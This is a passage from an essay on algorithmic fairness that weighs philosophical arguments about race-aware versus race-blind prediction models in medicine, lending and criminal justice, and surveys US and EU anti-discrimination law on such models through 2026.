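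This is a good reply to the general claim that welfare should always come first, but the theorem is still a problem. Most people who value fairness also accept the Pareto principle, and they may be surprised that they cannot hold both views without giving up something else.

One option is to give up continuity. Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, notes that an official could choose by welfare and use fairness only to break ties. The official would then choose the blind model if both models left everyone equally well off, but would switch to the race-aware model if it gave each patient even one extra cent.

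Chang's main proposal gives fairness a larger role by treating fair treatment as a right that people can waive. The official starts with the fairest policy and departs from it only if everyone prefers an alternative. One person's objection is enough to keep the fair policy, however much the others would gain from changing it. Kaplow and Shavell complain that under such a rule even a tiny saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that this happens only when everyone, including the victims of the unfairness, prefers the saving.

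The proposal also violates *independence*, the condition that the ranking of two policies should not depend on whether a third is available. Such violations are normal when people bargain over rights, though Kaplow and Shavell call them absurd. For example, a tenant might accept £1,000 to leave a flat if the law would otherwise let her stay for a month, but refuse it if she could stay for ten years.

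In a later exchange, Chang and two co-authors argued that the theorem allows different societies to use different welfare functions for reasons of fairness. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agreed but replied that this was irrelevant, because the fairness principles people actually defend apply within a single society. For example, someone who believes that punishment should fit the crime would prefer a legal system where punishments always fit to one where they never do, even if welfare is the same in both.

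Another reply is that some fairness principles don't rank states of the world. A doctor who refuses to lie to a patient can agree that the lie would make the patient better off and lead to a better state of affairs, but still believe she may not tell it. The theorem covers methods of ranking policies, so it doesn't show that every way of reaching a better state is permissible.

Real policies nearly always have losers, so a principle that requires unanimity rarely applies. Chang expects that an official who let people waive fairness would almost always make the same choices as one who didn't. The theorem gives a good reason to abandon a fairness rule when everyone would gain, but it doesn't cover the ordinary case in which some people gain and others lose.

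### Levelling down

Equality faces a similar objection. In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1991) distinguishes two reasons for wanting people to be equally well off. *Telic* egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, while *deontic* egalitarians believe that it is unjust because of how people brought it about, without claiming that it makes the world worse.

The *levelling-down objection* applies to the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, making the better-off worse off improves the world in one respect, even if nobody benefits. Parfit observes that most people find this hard to believe.

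Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that developers have been levelling down without meaning to. They imagine a model that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than White patients. Suppose it finds 90% of White cases and 70% of Black cases. The hospital lowers the threshold for Black patients until it finds 80% of their cases, and decides that going further would cause too many false alarms. It could stop there, but if it has to report equal rates, the easiest way to close the remaining gap is to relabel some high-risk White patients as low risk. It then misses another 100 of every 1,000 White patients who will get cancer, and finds no more cancers in Black patients.

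The usual way of building fair models encourages this because, as with equal screening rates, changing borderline decisions in every group loses the least accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with small changes to the Fairlearn code. Both examples reached parity partly by lowering the rate of the group that had been doing better. They also cite a study by Zietlow and co-authors in which most fairness methods in computer vision reduced the gap by finding a smaller share of true cases in *every* group.

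A developer who reports only the size of the gap cannot see any of this. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because the field ends up acting as if only equality mattered, although few of its members believe that.

The toolkit experiments are weaker evidence than the cancer example. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in one group's rate is not necessarily levelling down. If a bank has a fixed sum to lend, approving fewer men may be the only way to approve more women. The rates in these experiments also describe predictions on old datasets, so they do not show whether anybody was worse off.

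One proposed solution is to replace equal rates with a minimum rate for every group. With a minimum of 80%, the hospital would improve its results for Black patients without changing those for White patients. This prevents the worst cases of levelling down, but the rule still applies to a statistic rather than to patients' welfare. If the minimum were 95%, the hospital might have to scan thousands of people who could expect to be worse off for being scanned.

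### Can equality be good in one respect?

Most egalitarians answer the objection by saying that equality is one value among several. Parfit compares three outcomes for a population divided in half.

| Outcome | First half | Second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 199 | 200 | 199.5 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 | 150.5 |

Someone who cared only about equality would rank the first outcome highest, while a utilitarian would rank it lowest. A *pluralist* egalitarian, who cares about both equality and welfare, would probably rank the first outcome above the third and the second above the first, because the second has far more welfare than the first and almost no inequality. They would not let the hospital miss 100 more cancers, and could say that doing so would make things better in one respect but much worse overall.

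Parfit was not satisfied with this answer. He later argued that we should reject a theory that makes implausible claims about which facts can make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are sensible (Parfit 2012). On this view, it is already a mistake to think that missing the extra cancers is better in *any* way.

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends egalitarians in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*. He argues that the levelling down objection gets its force from the assumption that nothing can be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for somebody. Many people reject that assumption in other cases. They would think something was wrong if the cruellest people who ever lived enjoyed a happier afterlife than the kindest, even if it was bad for no one.

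This debate matters less for algorithms than it might seem, because a pluralist and a critic of equality both want the hospital to leave the White patients' scores alone. They would disagree only if the loss to White patients were small. The deontic view gives more practical guidance. If the hospital's model works badly for Black patients because the developers trained it mostly on White patients, somebody's negligence caused the gap. The remedy is to collect better data, not to make the model worse for other people.

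Levelling down may also have good or bad effects later on. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public pools rather than let Black and White residents share them. Everyone lost the pools, but the decision still insulted Black residents. They contrast this with Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. The county levelled down in support of the excluded group and meant the measure to be temporary, whereas quietly letting an algorithm miss more cancers serves no such purpose.

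### A patient who loses a test

Defenders of fair procedure have several other arguments, which do not all support the same rules. A version of the diabetes example helps to separate them. Suppose a race-blind model gives 1,000 White patients a risk of 1.9%, although their true risk is 1.3%. With a threshold of 1.5%, the clinic tests them all. If it switches to a race-aware model, it tests none of them. It misses 13 cases of diabetes but avoids 1,000 tests, whose burden equals the benefit of 15 diagnoses, so the group gains on balance. One of the 13 is Paul. The clinic would have tested him if he had been Asian, with the same age and weight.

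### Lotteries and claims

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond described a choice between giving a benefit to one of two people for certain and tossing a coin to decide which of them gets it. Either way, one person benefits and one doesn't, so a utilitarian is indifferent. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the other person a fair chance. Parfit also allows that justice may require a lottery when a good cannot be divided.

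A consequentialist can try to account for the value of a fair lottery by applying a prioritarian function to people's prospects. Suppose two people could receive a benefit worth 1, and the function sums the square roots of their expected benefits. The sum is 1 if one person is certain to get the benefit, and about 1.41 if a fair coin toss will decide. But once the coin lands in favour of the first person, giving them the benefit has a value of 1 and tossing again has a value of 1.41, so the planner should keep tossing for ever. The natural reply is that the loser has already had a fair chance, but this relies on the earlier procedure.

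Lotteries are useful when an algorithm cannot or should not distinguish between people. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan imagine an employer who uses a model to find every applicant who is qualified or could learn on the job, then draws lots among them to avoid reinforcing unequal schooling. But Diamond's argument doesn't help Paul, because nobody else gets the test he loses, and a lottery would only give tests to more people who could expect to be worse off with them.

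The philosopher John Broome explains why lotteries are fair. In his theory, some reasons for giving a person a good are *claims*, meaning that we owe it to that person. Fairness requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. When two people have equal claims to one kidney, we cannot satisfy both equally, but we can give both an equal chance. Broome thinks other reasons can outweigh fairness. If one of the two is a surgeon who will save many lives, that is a reason to give her the kidney, but it doesn't strengthen her claim, so giving her the kidney without a lottery is still unfair to the other patient.

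If patients' claims to a test depend on their expected benefit, Broome's account favours the race-aware model. An Asian patient with a 2% risk has a stronger claim than a White patient with a 1.3% risk, and a race-blind model can give the test to the patient with the weaker claim. Race is used here only as evidence of how strong a claim is. Paul could object that his claim depends on his actually having diabetes, which makes it as strong as anyone's. But the clinic doesn't know this, and it could say the same to any undiagnosed patient whom any model fails to select.

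With jail, however, an innocent defendant's claim to freedom does not seem to become weaker when other people of the same race have committed more crimes. If it does not, a court could not use Broome's theory to justify race-aware detention merely by showing that the predictions are accurate.

### Constraints and complaints

Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, used the term *side constraint* for a limit on what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. A side constraint differs from a goal with a very large weight. Suppose a government agency could stop two banks from discriminating by discriminating once itself. An official whose overriding goal was to minimise discrimination would do it, but one who regarded the ban on discrimination as a side constraint would refuse, because the constraint concerns what she herself does.

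Nachbar (2021), in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that legal rules on discrimination generally work as constraints of this kind, so they do not give engineers a fairness function to maximise. If "never refuse people something because of their race" is also a moral constraint, the race-aware clinic violates it, and the gain to the other 987 patients does not justify the violation.

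However, people can usually waive a constraint that protects them, as patients do when they consent to surgery. Before anyone knows who has diabetes, all 1,000 patients have the same 1.3% risk, and each can expect to do better without the test. If the clinic explained this, Paul would have good reason to agree to go without it. Coleman warns against treating a preference as consent, because people sometimes reject an option they prefer if they think it is wrong. So the clinic would have to ask patients for their consent, and offer the test to anyone who still wanted it.

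Waiving the constraint is less plausible if the person who will lose can be identified in advance. Suppose a race-aware bail tool leads a court to release 40 more Black defendants and to jail one, Marcus, whom a race-blind tool would have released. Marcus can see from his score that he will be jailed, so he has no reason to consent, and the 40 others cannot consent for him.

Some philosophers would compare the two tools by asking what each person could say against them. Card and Smith quote T. M. Scanlon's version of this test, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Paul's complaint is weak, because the clinic can answer that it made the best decision for him on the evidence it had. The court can't give Marcus that answer, because it is jailing him for the sake of other people, and part of its reason is his race.

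But if the court keeps the blind tool, the 40 people who stay in jail because it misread their records also have a complaint, and each of them loses as much as Marcus would. A consequentialist adds up the losses and chooses the race-aware tool. Someone who compares complaints one at a time cannot simply count them, and must decide whether it is worse to be jailed because a court used race or because it ignored race. Those who think the first is worse have a reason to keep the tool blind, but they should admit that this seriously harms Black defendants as a group.

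A ban on using race doesn't cover every complaint about procedure. Castro and colleagues describe a graduate school that requires a test held only on a minority's religious holiday. The school shuts out most of the minority without ever looking at anyone's religion. They also describe an employer who knows that anxiety about stereotypes lowers a minority's test scores, and who uses group membership to correct the scores and judge people on their merits.

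### The coin flippers

Parity rules are harder to defend than blinding, because one argument against them does not depend on welfare. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, lists eleven proposed fairness criteria, each requiring some statistic to be equal across groups. He argues that a perfectly fair algorithm can violate all of them except calibration.

In his example, people enter one of two rooms at random, each carrying a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm predicts who will flip heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%, ignoring which room the person is in. Nobody could make better predictions, although some predictions will be wrong because coin flips are random. The table shows the expected results.

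| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with 12.5% | 10 with a 60% chance of heads, 10 with 40% |
| People who flip heads | 50% | 50% |
| People the algorithm predicts will flip heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| All errors | 20% | 40% |

The rooms have the same base rate, but every other rate differs. The algorithm would have given each person in Room B the same score in Room A, so it has not wronged any of them for being in Room B. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates are not in themselves unfair, though he accepts that they may be evidence of unfairness. He is discussing predictions, not what people do with them. The example goes further than the well-known proofs that fairness criteria conflict, because those proofs apply when base rates differ,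 and here they are the same.

Deborah Hellman's defence of error rates holds up better than most against this example. She argues that equal accuracy among people with the same prediction concerns what we should believe about them, while fairness is mainly about how we treat them. The balance between false positives and false negatives can reveal whether a decision-maker cares less about mistakes that hurt one group. In Room A the false positive rate is three times the false negative rate, and in Room B the two are equal, so an auditor might suspect that the algorithm was harsher on Room A. She would drop that suspicion after finding that the algorithm used the same threshold for everybody. This fits Hellman's view, because she treats an unequal ratio as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness.

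Others doubt that the example tells us much about real systems. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the criteria are not necessary for fairness in every automated system, but argues that they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. Real systems do differ from Hedden's example in important ways. The labels in his example state each person's own chance, while a bank's score is an average over other people who look similar on paper. His example also assigns people to rooms by chance, but race affects where people live, how police treat them and what their records contain.

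Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that could support some parity rules: people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm. Whether it supports a parity rule depends on which features those are. If how people's coins land justifies unequal outcomes, then someone who will flip tails is worse off in Room B, with a 40% chance of a false prediction instead of 30%. If the chance on the label justifies them, everyone with the same label has the same prospects, and the principle requires no correction.

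The diabetes dispute has the same structure. Equal false negative rates look fair if people deserve a test because they have diabetes, and a single threshold looks fair if they deserve one because of their risk. The second view is more plausible for a clinic, because it has to decide whom to test before it knows who is ill.

### Simple rules for fallible officials

An official could care only about results and still follow a simple rule, because trying to get the best result in each case leads to worse results overall. This position lies between following fair procedures for their own sake and judging every case by its effects. Card and Smith mention two reasons philosophers have given for it: individuals are bad at working out the best action in each situation, and shared rules help people coordinate and give them better incentives.

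Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, connects this idea to Kaplow and Shavell's argument. He uses R. M. Hare's distinction between *intuitive* moral thinking, which relies on ingrained principles, and *critical* thinking, which compares the consequences of every option. Kaplow and Shavell accept that people use fairness norms in everyday life, but they want legal and policy analysts to do only critical thinking. Taggart points out that a theory can be *indirectly self-defeating*, meaning that people who pursue its aims achieve them less well than people who aim at something else. If this is true of welfare, an analyst who wants to promote it might do more good by not comparing consequences.

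Developers and officials have reason to distrust their own calculations. A lender that wants to use race will easily believe that doing so helps borrowers, because its staff choose the measure of benefit, hold the data and gain if the answer is yes. Even an honest estimate can do harm if the public sees it as an excuse. Patients who distrust a clinic, for example, may ignore its advice.

How strict a rule should be depends on how often people would misuse its exceptions. Suppose officials propose 100 exceptions to a ban on using race. Twenty would help people and 80 would hurt them, and each harmful exception would do twice as much harm as a helpful one would do good.

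| Policy | Helpful exceptions approved | Harmful exceptions approved | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loose review | 16 | 24 | −32 |
| Strict review | 12 | 4 | +4 |

An absolute ban is much better than a loose review here, even though it rules out all 20 helpful exceptions. A strict review is slightly better than the ban, unless the exceptions reduce public trust by more than 4 units. The case for allowing exceptions would be stronger if officials were more honest or the evidence were better.

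The traditional objection is that this turns into worship of rules. It seems irrational for an official who cares only about helping people to keep a rule when they know that breaking it would help. A defender can reply that the officials who proposed the 80 harmful exceptions may have felt just as sure. That is a reason to demand better evidence than a feeling of certainty, but not to keep the rule once officials have that evidence. Anyone who defends fairness rules this way should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

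### What would justify breaking the rule?

At a minimum, the evidence should measure the outcome that matters, come from someone who doesn't profit from the answer, and show a gain large enough to outweigh the likely loss of trust. Past cases suggest that some evidence would fail these tests.

The race adjustment for kidney function would probably have failed a demanding standard for exceptions, because nobody had shown that it improved patients' lives. Such a standard might therefore have prevented the transplant delays the adjustment caused. Race-aware pricing of personal loans would also fail, since the lender would collect much of the benefit and no one has measured the effect on borrowers' lives.

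Race-aware diabetes screening does better, because the risk estimates come from blood tests and the researchers had no obvious financial stake. But unless tests are scarce, the average gain is so small that a slight loss of trust could cancel it.

A health system could settle much of this by randomly assigning some clinics to a race-aware model and others to a race-blind one. It would tell patients which model their clinic used, then count how many people in each racial group took the test, got a diagnosis and came back for treatment. The counts would show whether patients avoided the race-aware clinics.

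No experiment could show that it is acceptable to judge people by race, and someone who regards blinding an algorithm to race as a side constraint need not abandon it for a small gain in health. But many people who believe in constraints also think it is right to break them when the stakes are high enough, as when breaking a promise would save a life. For them, too, it matters how many people a fair procedure would leave sick or in jail.

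## Does the law let a decision-maker use race to improve outcomes?

American law generally forbids lenders and employers from using a person's race to change their score or the threshold they face, even if doing so would make people better off. It gives them more room to use data on race to test a model and replace it with a better one. Hospitals have somewhat more freedom than lenders or employers, though it is unclear how much.

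### Treatment and impact

American discrimination law covers both how people make decisions and what effects those decisions have. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that hurts one group more than another without sufficient justification.

Accurate prediction does not excuse disparate treatment. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles could not make female employees pay more than men into a pension fund, even though women live longer on average and so draw more from it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main law on employment discrimination, protects individuals rather than groups, and many women die younger than the average man.

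When a government classifies people by race, it must also satisfy the constitutional test of *strict scrutiny* by showing that the classification is necessary to achieve a compelling purpose. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act extends this test to organisations that take federal money, including most universities and hospitals.

In 2023, the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The universities had argued that their policies had benefits, such as training future leaders. The Court replied that judges could not measure these benefits or tell when a university had achieved them. It added that when places are limited, favoring some applicants because of their race disadvantages others. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life.

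Strict scrutiny is close to a side constraint, but a strong enough purpose can satisfy it. The Court has accepted very few purposes, such as remedying specific past discrimination and preventing race riots in prisons. The case for using race to improve medical predictions might be stronger than Harvard's case for using it to promote diversity, because a hospital can measure the improvement, and testing one patient for diabetes need not deny a test to another. It is unclear whether judges would agree.

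The doctrine of disparate impact comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. These requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither had much to do with performance on the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. It held that Congress cared about "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

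Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. Suppose an employer's screening model passes 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants. A lawsuit over that difference has three steps.

1. The applicants must show that the model causes the disparity.
2. The employer must show that the model is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

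Like a consequentialist critique, the third step compares the employer's rule with another available rule, but it compares their disparities rather than their effects on people's welfare. The employer could close the gap by levelling down. A policy that is good for patients can also produce a disparity, as the single threshold for diabetes screening does.

### Race as a model input

Using race as a model input and setting separate thresholds by race are the riskiest designs legally, because two people who match on everything else can get different decisions. Title VII forbids employers to treat people differently in this way. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and its implementing rule, Regulation B, bars them from considering either when they assess an applicant.

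Showing that every group gains on average is a weak defence, because someone will usually have done better under the blind model, as Paul did in the diabetes example, and that person can sue. White plaintiffs face the same legal standard as Black plaintiffs. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that courts may not impose extra requirements on majority-group plaintiffs who claim disparate treatment under Title VII.

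### Race in training and testing

A developer can also use race to build or check a model without giving it the race of the people it scores. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers often wrongly assume that any attention to race discriminates against White people, then ask whether affirmative action law excuses it. Kim would first ask whether the particular use of race discriminates at all. Developers make many choices about data, labels and inputs, and correcting a choice that hurt Black people does not deprive White people of anything they were entitled to.

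Researchers needed data on race to discover the bias in the care management algorithm, for example, but the new label that reduced the bias applied to every patient in the same way.

The main obstacle is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, saw that White candidates had done best, and discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to make it fair to people of every race. A developer who compares several models before using any of them therefore faces less legal risk than one who cancels scores afterwards.

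Nachbar suggests treating the decision to reject an old algorithm separately from the decision to adopt a new one, because different legal requirements apply to each. For example, a bank might drop a model because it misjudges Black applicants, then choose the replacement that best predicts repayment. He thinks altering a process to produce balanced results is much harder to defend.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, takes a stricter view. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The argument relies partly on a Supreme Court case about electoral districts and partly on a dissent, so it is not settled law for hiring.

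If courts accept that view, a developer's purpose could decide the case. Retraining a model because its scores are wrong for one group would be easier to defend than retraining it until approval rates match. Disparate learning processes, which adjust the weights on other inputs to equalise results, would be especially vulnerable to challenge. The strictest form of blinding trains a model with race and then enters the same race for everybody. It is harder to classify because race affects how the model is built, but nobody's own race changes their score.

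### Different thresholds by group

The 1991 amendments to Title VII forbid employers to adjust scores on hiring tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race or sex. Employers therefore cannot use the separate thresholds that Kleinberg and colleagues suggested for favouring a disadvantaged group on these tests.

The ban seems to apply even when an adjustment would make scores more accurate. In the earlier example of biased performance reviews, lowering the women's cut-off by ten points would correct the managers' error, but the cut-off would then depend on sex. It is safer to retrain the model on a better measure of productivity, if the employer has one.

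Separate loan thresholds by race would also be disparate treatment. Separate thresholds at a university or public hospital would face strict scrutiny, and the Harvard ruling suggests that few would survive it.

### Why checking inputs is not enough

A regulator could enforce the ban on disparate treatment by checking which inputs a model uses. The legal scholar Talia Gillis criticizes relying on this method in *The Input Fallacy* (2022). She uses mortgage data to simulate how an algorithm would price loans, and argues that neither excluding race nor banning its proxies ensures fair results, and that including race can sometimes reduce disparities.

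Gillis wants regulators to test what a pricing rule does to borrowers instead of inspecting its inputs. Such tests would detect problems that inspection misses, such as the mispriced loans in the fintech audit. They would still measure prices rather than welfare, and regulators would have to decide which price differences are acceptable. In that audit, greater accuracy would have raised Black borrowers' interest rates.

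### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability, which is based on a practice's effects, "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It told agencies to give such cases low priority. An executive order cannot repeal laws passed by Congress, so the statutes and the government's enforcement policy now differ.

| Area and statute | Does the statute cover disparate impact? | Federal policy in late 2026 |
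|---|---|---|
| Hiring (Title VII) | Yes, explicitly since 1991 | The Justice Department reads it very narrowly |
| Credit (Equal Credit Opportunity Act) | Disputed | Regulators say no and have stopped enforcing it |
| Housing, including mortgages (Fair Housing Act) | Yes, according to a 2015 Supreme Court ruling | Low priority under the executive order |
| Federally funded programmes (Title VI) | No, but agencies' regulations did | The justice and health departments have removed those provisions |

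In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. The Office argues that almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will hire by race to avoid them. It would presume that background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job.

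*Ricci* shows that the worry about incentives is reasonable. But the Office's proposed standard is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, which concerned an intelligence test and a high-school diploma requirement. The Office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of hidden discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. Few screening algorithms could be unlawful under the Office's standard, because even a model that predicted performance only slightly better than chance would have a plausible connection to the job.

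Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC under President Biden, defends the older reading in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She points out that the law forbids only unjustified impact and protects workers of every race, and argues that it gives employers a reason to check whether AI screening tools work. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test, although many had already done the work successfully. Examining the test's effects showed that it was a bad way to choose drivers.

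The Office's opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims survive, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over a screening model even if the EEOC will not.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has gone further on credit by changing Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the new version, which took effect on 21 July 2026, removes the "effects test". It is uncertain whether courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the statute, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. A regulation still protects lenders more than a policy statement does, because the statute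 shields those who rely on the Bureau's rules in good faith.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees some lenders, especially in car finance, announced in August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims of any kind. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that the credit statute covers only intentional discrimination, which the FTC will still prosecute. The FTC also dropped continuing obligations in three settlements with car dealers, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Lina Khan, the previous chair, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under the credit statute. The FTC answers that those courts did not apply the Supreme Court's 2015 test for reading such statutes.

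States can still enforce their own disparate impact laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general declared in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal and state protections against unjustified impact remain in force, and that neither the president nor agencies can rewrite them. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written disparate impact into state law, according to American Banker. A national employer that stopped testing its algorithms because of the federal change would still risk lawsuits in those states.

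### The American rule on medical tools

Health care has a separate rule under the Affordable Care Act, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024). It covers any tool that supports decisions about patients' care, from AI software to a paper flowchart. Hospitals, insurers and other organisations that the Act covers must not discriminate through such tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

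The rule doesn't ban race as an input. While the government was drafting it, the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked it to allow appropriate uses of race in clinical decisions and warned against deterring beneficial algorithms. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) confirmed in June that the regulation's core protections remain in effect.

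In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the last days of the Biden administration, the HHS Office for Civil Rights explained how it would apply the rule. It described race as a more suspect input than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose. A hospital could switch to the race-free kidney formula, or keep the race-adjusted one and ensure that Black patients did not get fewer referrals or transplant listings because of it. Other options included auditing a tool's results, letting staff override it and telling patients about it.

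The duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs, so it has the weakness that Gillis identified in lending. The algorithm that predicted medical costs did not use race, so a hospital looking only for race inputs would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a violation may be difficult to prove. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, although it will still treat statistical disparities as possible evidence of intent.

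Enforcement of the 2024 rule is also uncertain. The American College of Radiology reported that reorganising the department and removing online guidance had made its intentions less clear.

### Using sensitive data to find bias in Europe

Europe's restrictions on collecting ethnicity data can stop organisations from discovering that a model works badly for a minority. The EU AI Act originally made an exception only for companies that supply "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring and credit scoring. A 2026 amendment extends the exception to suppliers and users of all AI systems, according to the law firm Freshfields.

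The new Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, allows suppliers of high-risk systems to process such data only when strictly necessary. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists further safeguards, such as replacing names with codes, controlling access, limiting onward sharing and deleting the data promptly. EDRi, a European digital rights group, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendment weakens or complicates the protection of sensitive data.

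The permission covers finding and correcting bias but does not extend to scoring people by ethnicity. Separate European laws ban direct racial discrimination in employment and in the supply of goods and services. The amendment does not require anyone to look for bias. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include examining data for bias, but the amendment delayed these requirements until December 2027 for most such systems and until August 2028 for those that are part of products already regulated.

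### What a lender, employer or hospital could do

An American lender could not lawfully use a race-aware model to approve or price loans, even if it were convinced that the model was better for everyone. It could instead look for the facts that race stands in for. For example, if borrowers with the same credit history differ in whether relatives can help them through a bad month, data on savings might capture some of that difference. The lender could also offer better terms to everyone with a low income.

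Lenders could also use a *special purpose credit programme* to direct loans to groups that had lacked access to credit. The new Regulation B restricts for-profit lenders' use of race or sex to select borrowers for these programmes. In August 2026, seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged the programmes (National Credit Union Administration [NCUA], 2026).

Even testing for bias is awkward, because Regulation B has long barred lenders from asking most applicants for non-mortgage loans about their race. Lenders can estimate race from names and addresses, as the fintech audit did, but the FTC now criticises that method as unreliable.

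An employer has more freedom to test models. Before using any, it could compare several, discard those that predict performance less well, and choose the remaining model with the smallest racial gap. It would then apply the same threshold to everyone. This would help it defend against a disparate-impact lawsuit, since plaintiffs could not easily point to a better alternative. To reduce the risk of a disparate-treatment lawsuit, it should have job-related reasons for its choice and avoid setting a target for the racial make-up of its staff.

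A hospital has the best case for using race itself, especially if treatment is plentiful. It would need evidence that race improves the predictions and that other inputs cannot replace it, and it should check the results for each group. Even then, a patient could sue under Title VI and might win.

A hospital that wanted to avoid this risk could keep a race-blind model and lower the threshold for everyone, but that can do more harm than good. In the earlier example of two groups with diabetes risks of 0.8% and 1.8%, testing everyone would gain the equivalent of three diagnoses in the second group and lose seven in the first. It might be better to give every patient a leaflet explaining how risk varies between groups and offer a test to anyone who wants one. The hospital would then treat everyone alike, though patients who didn't read the leaflet would not benefit.
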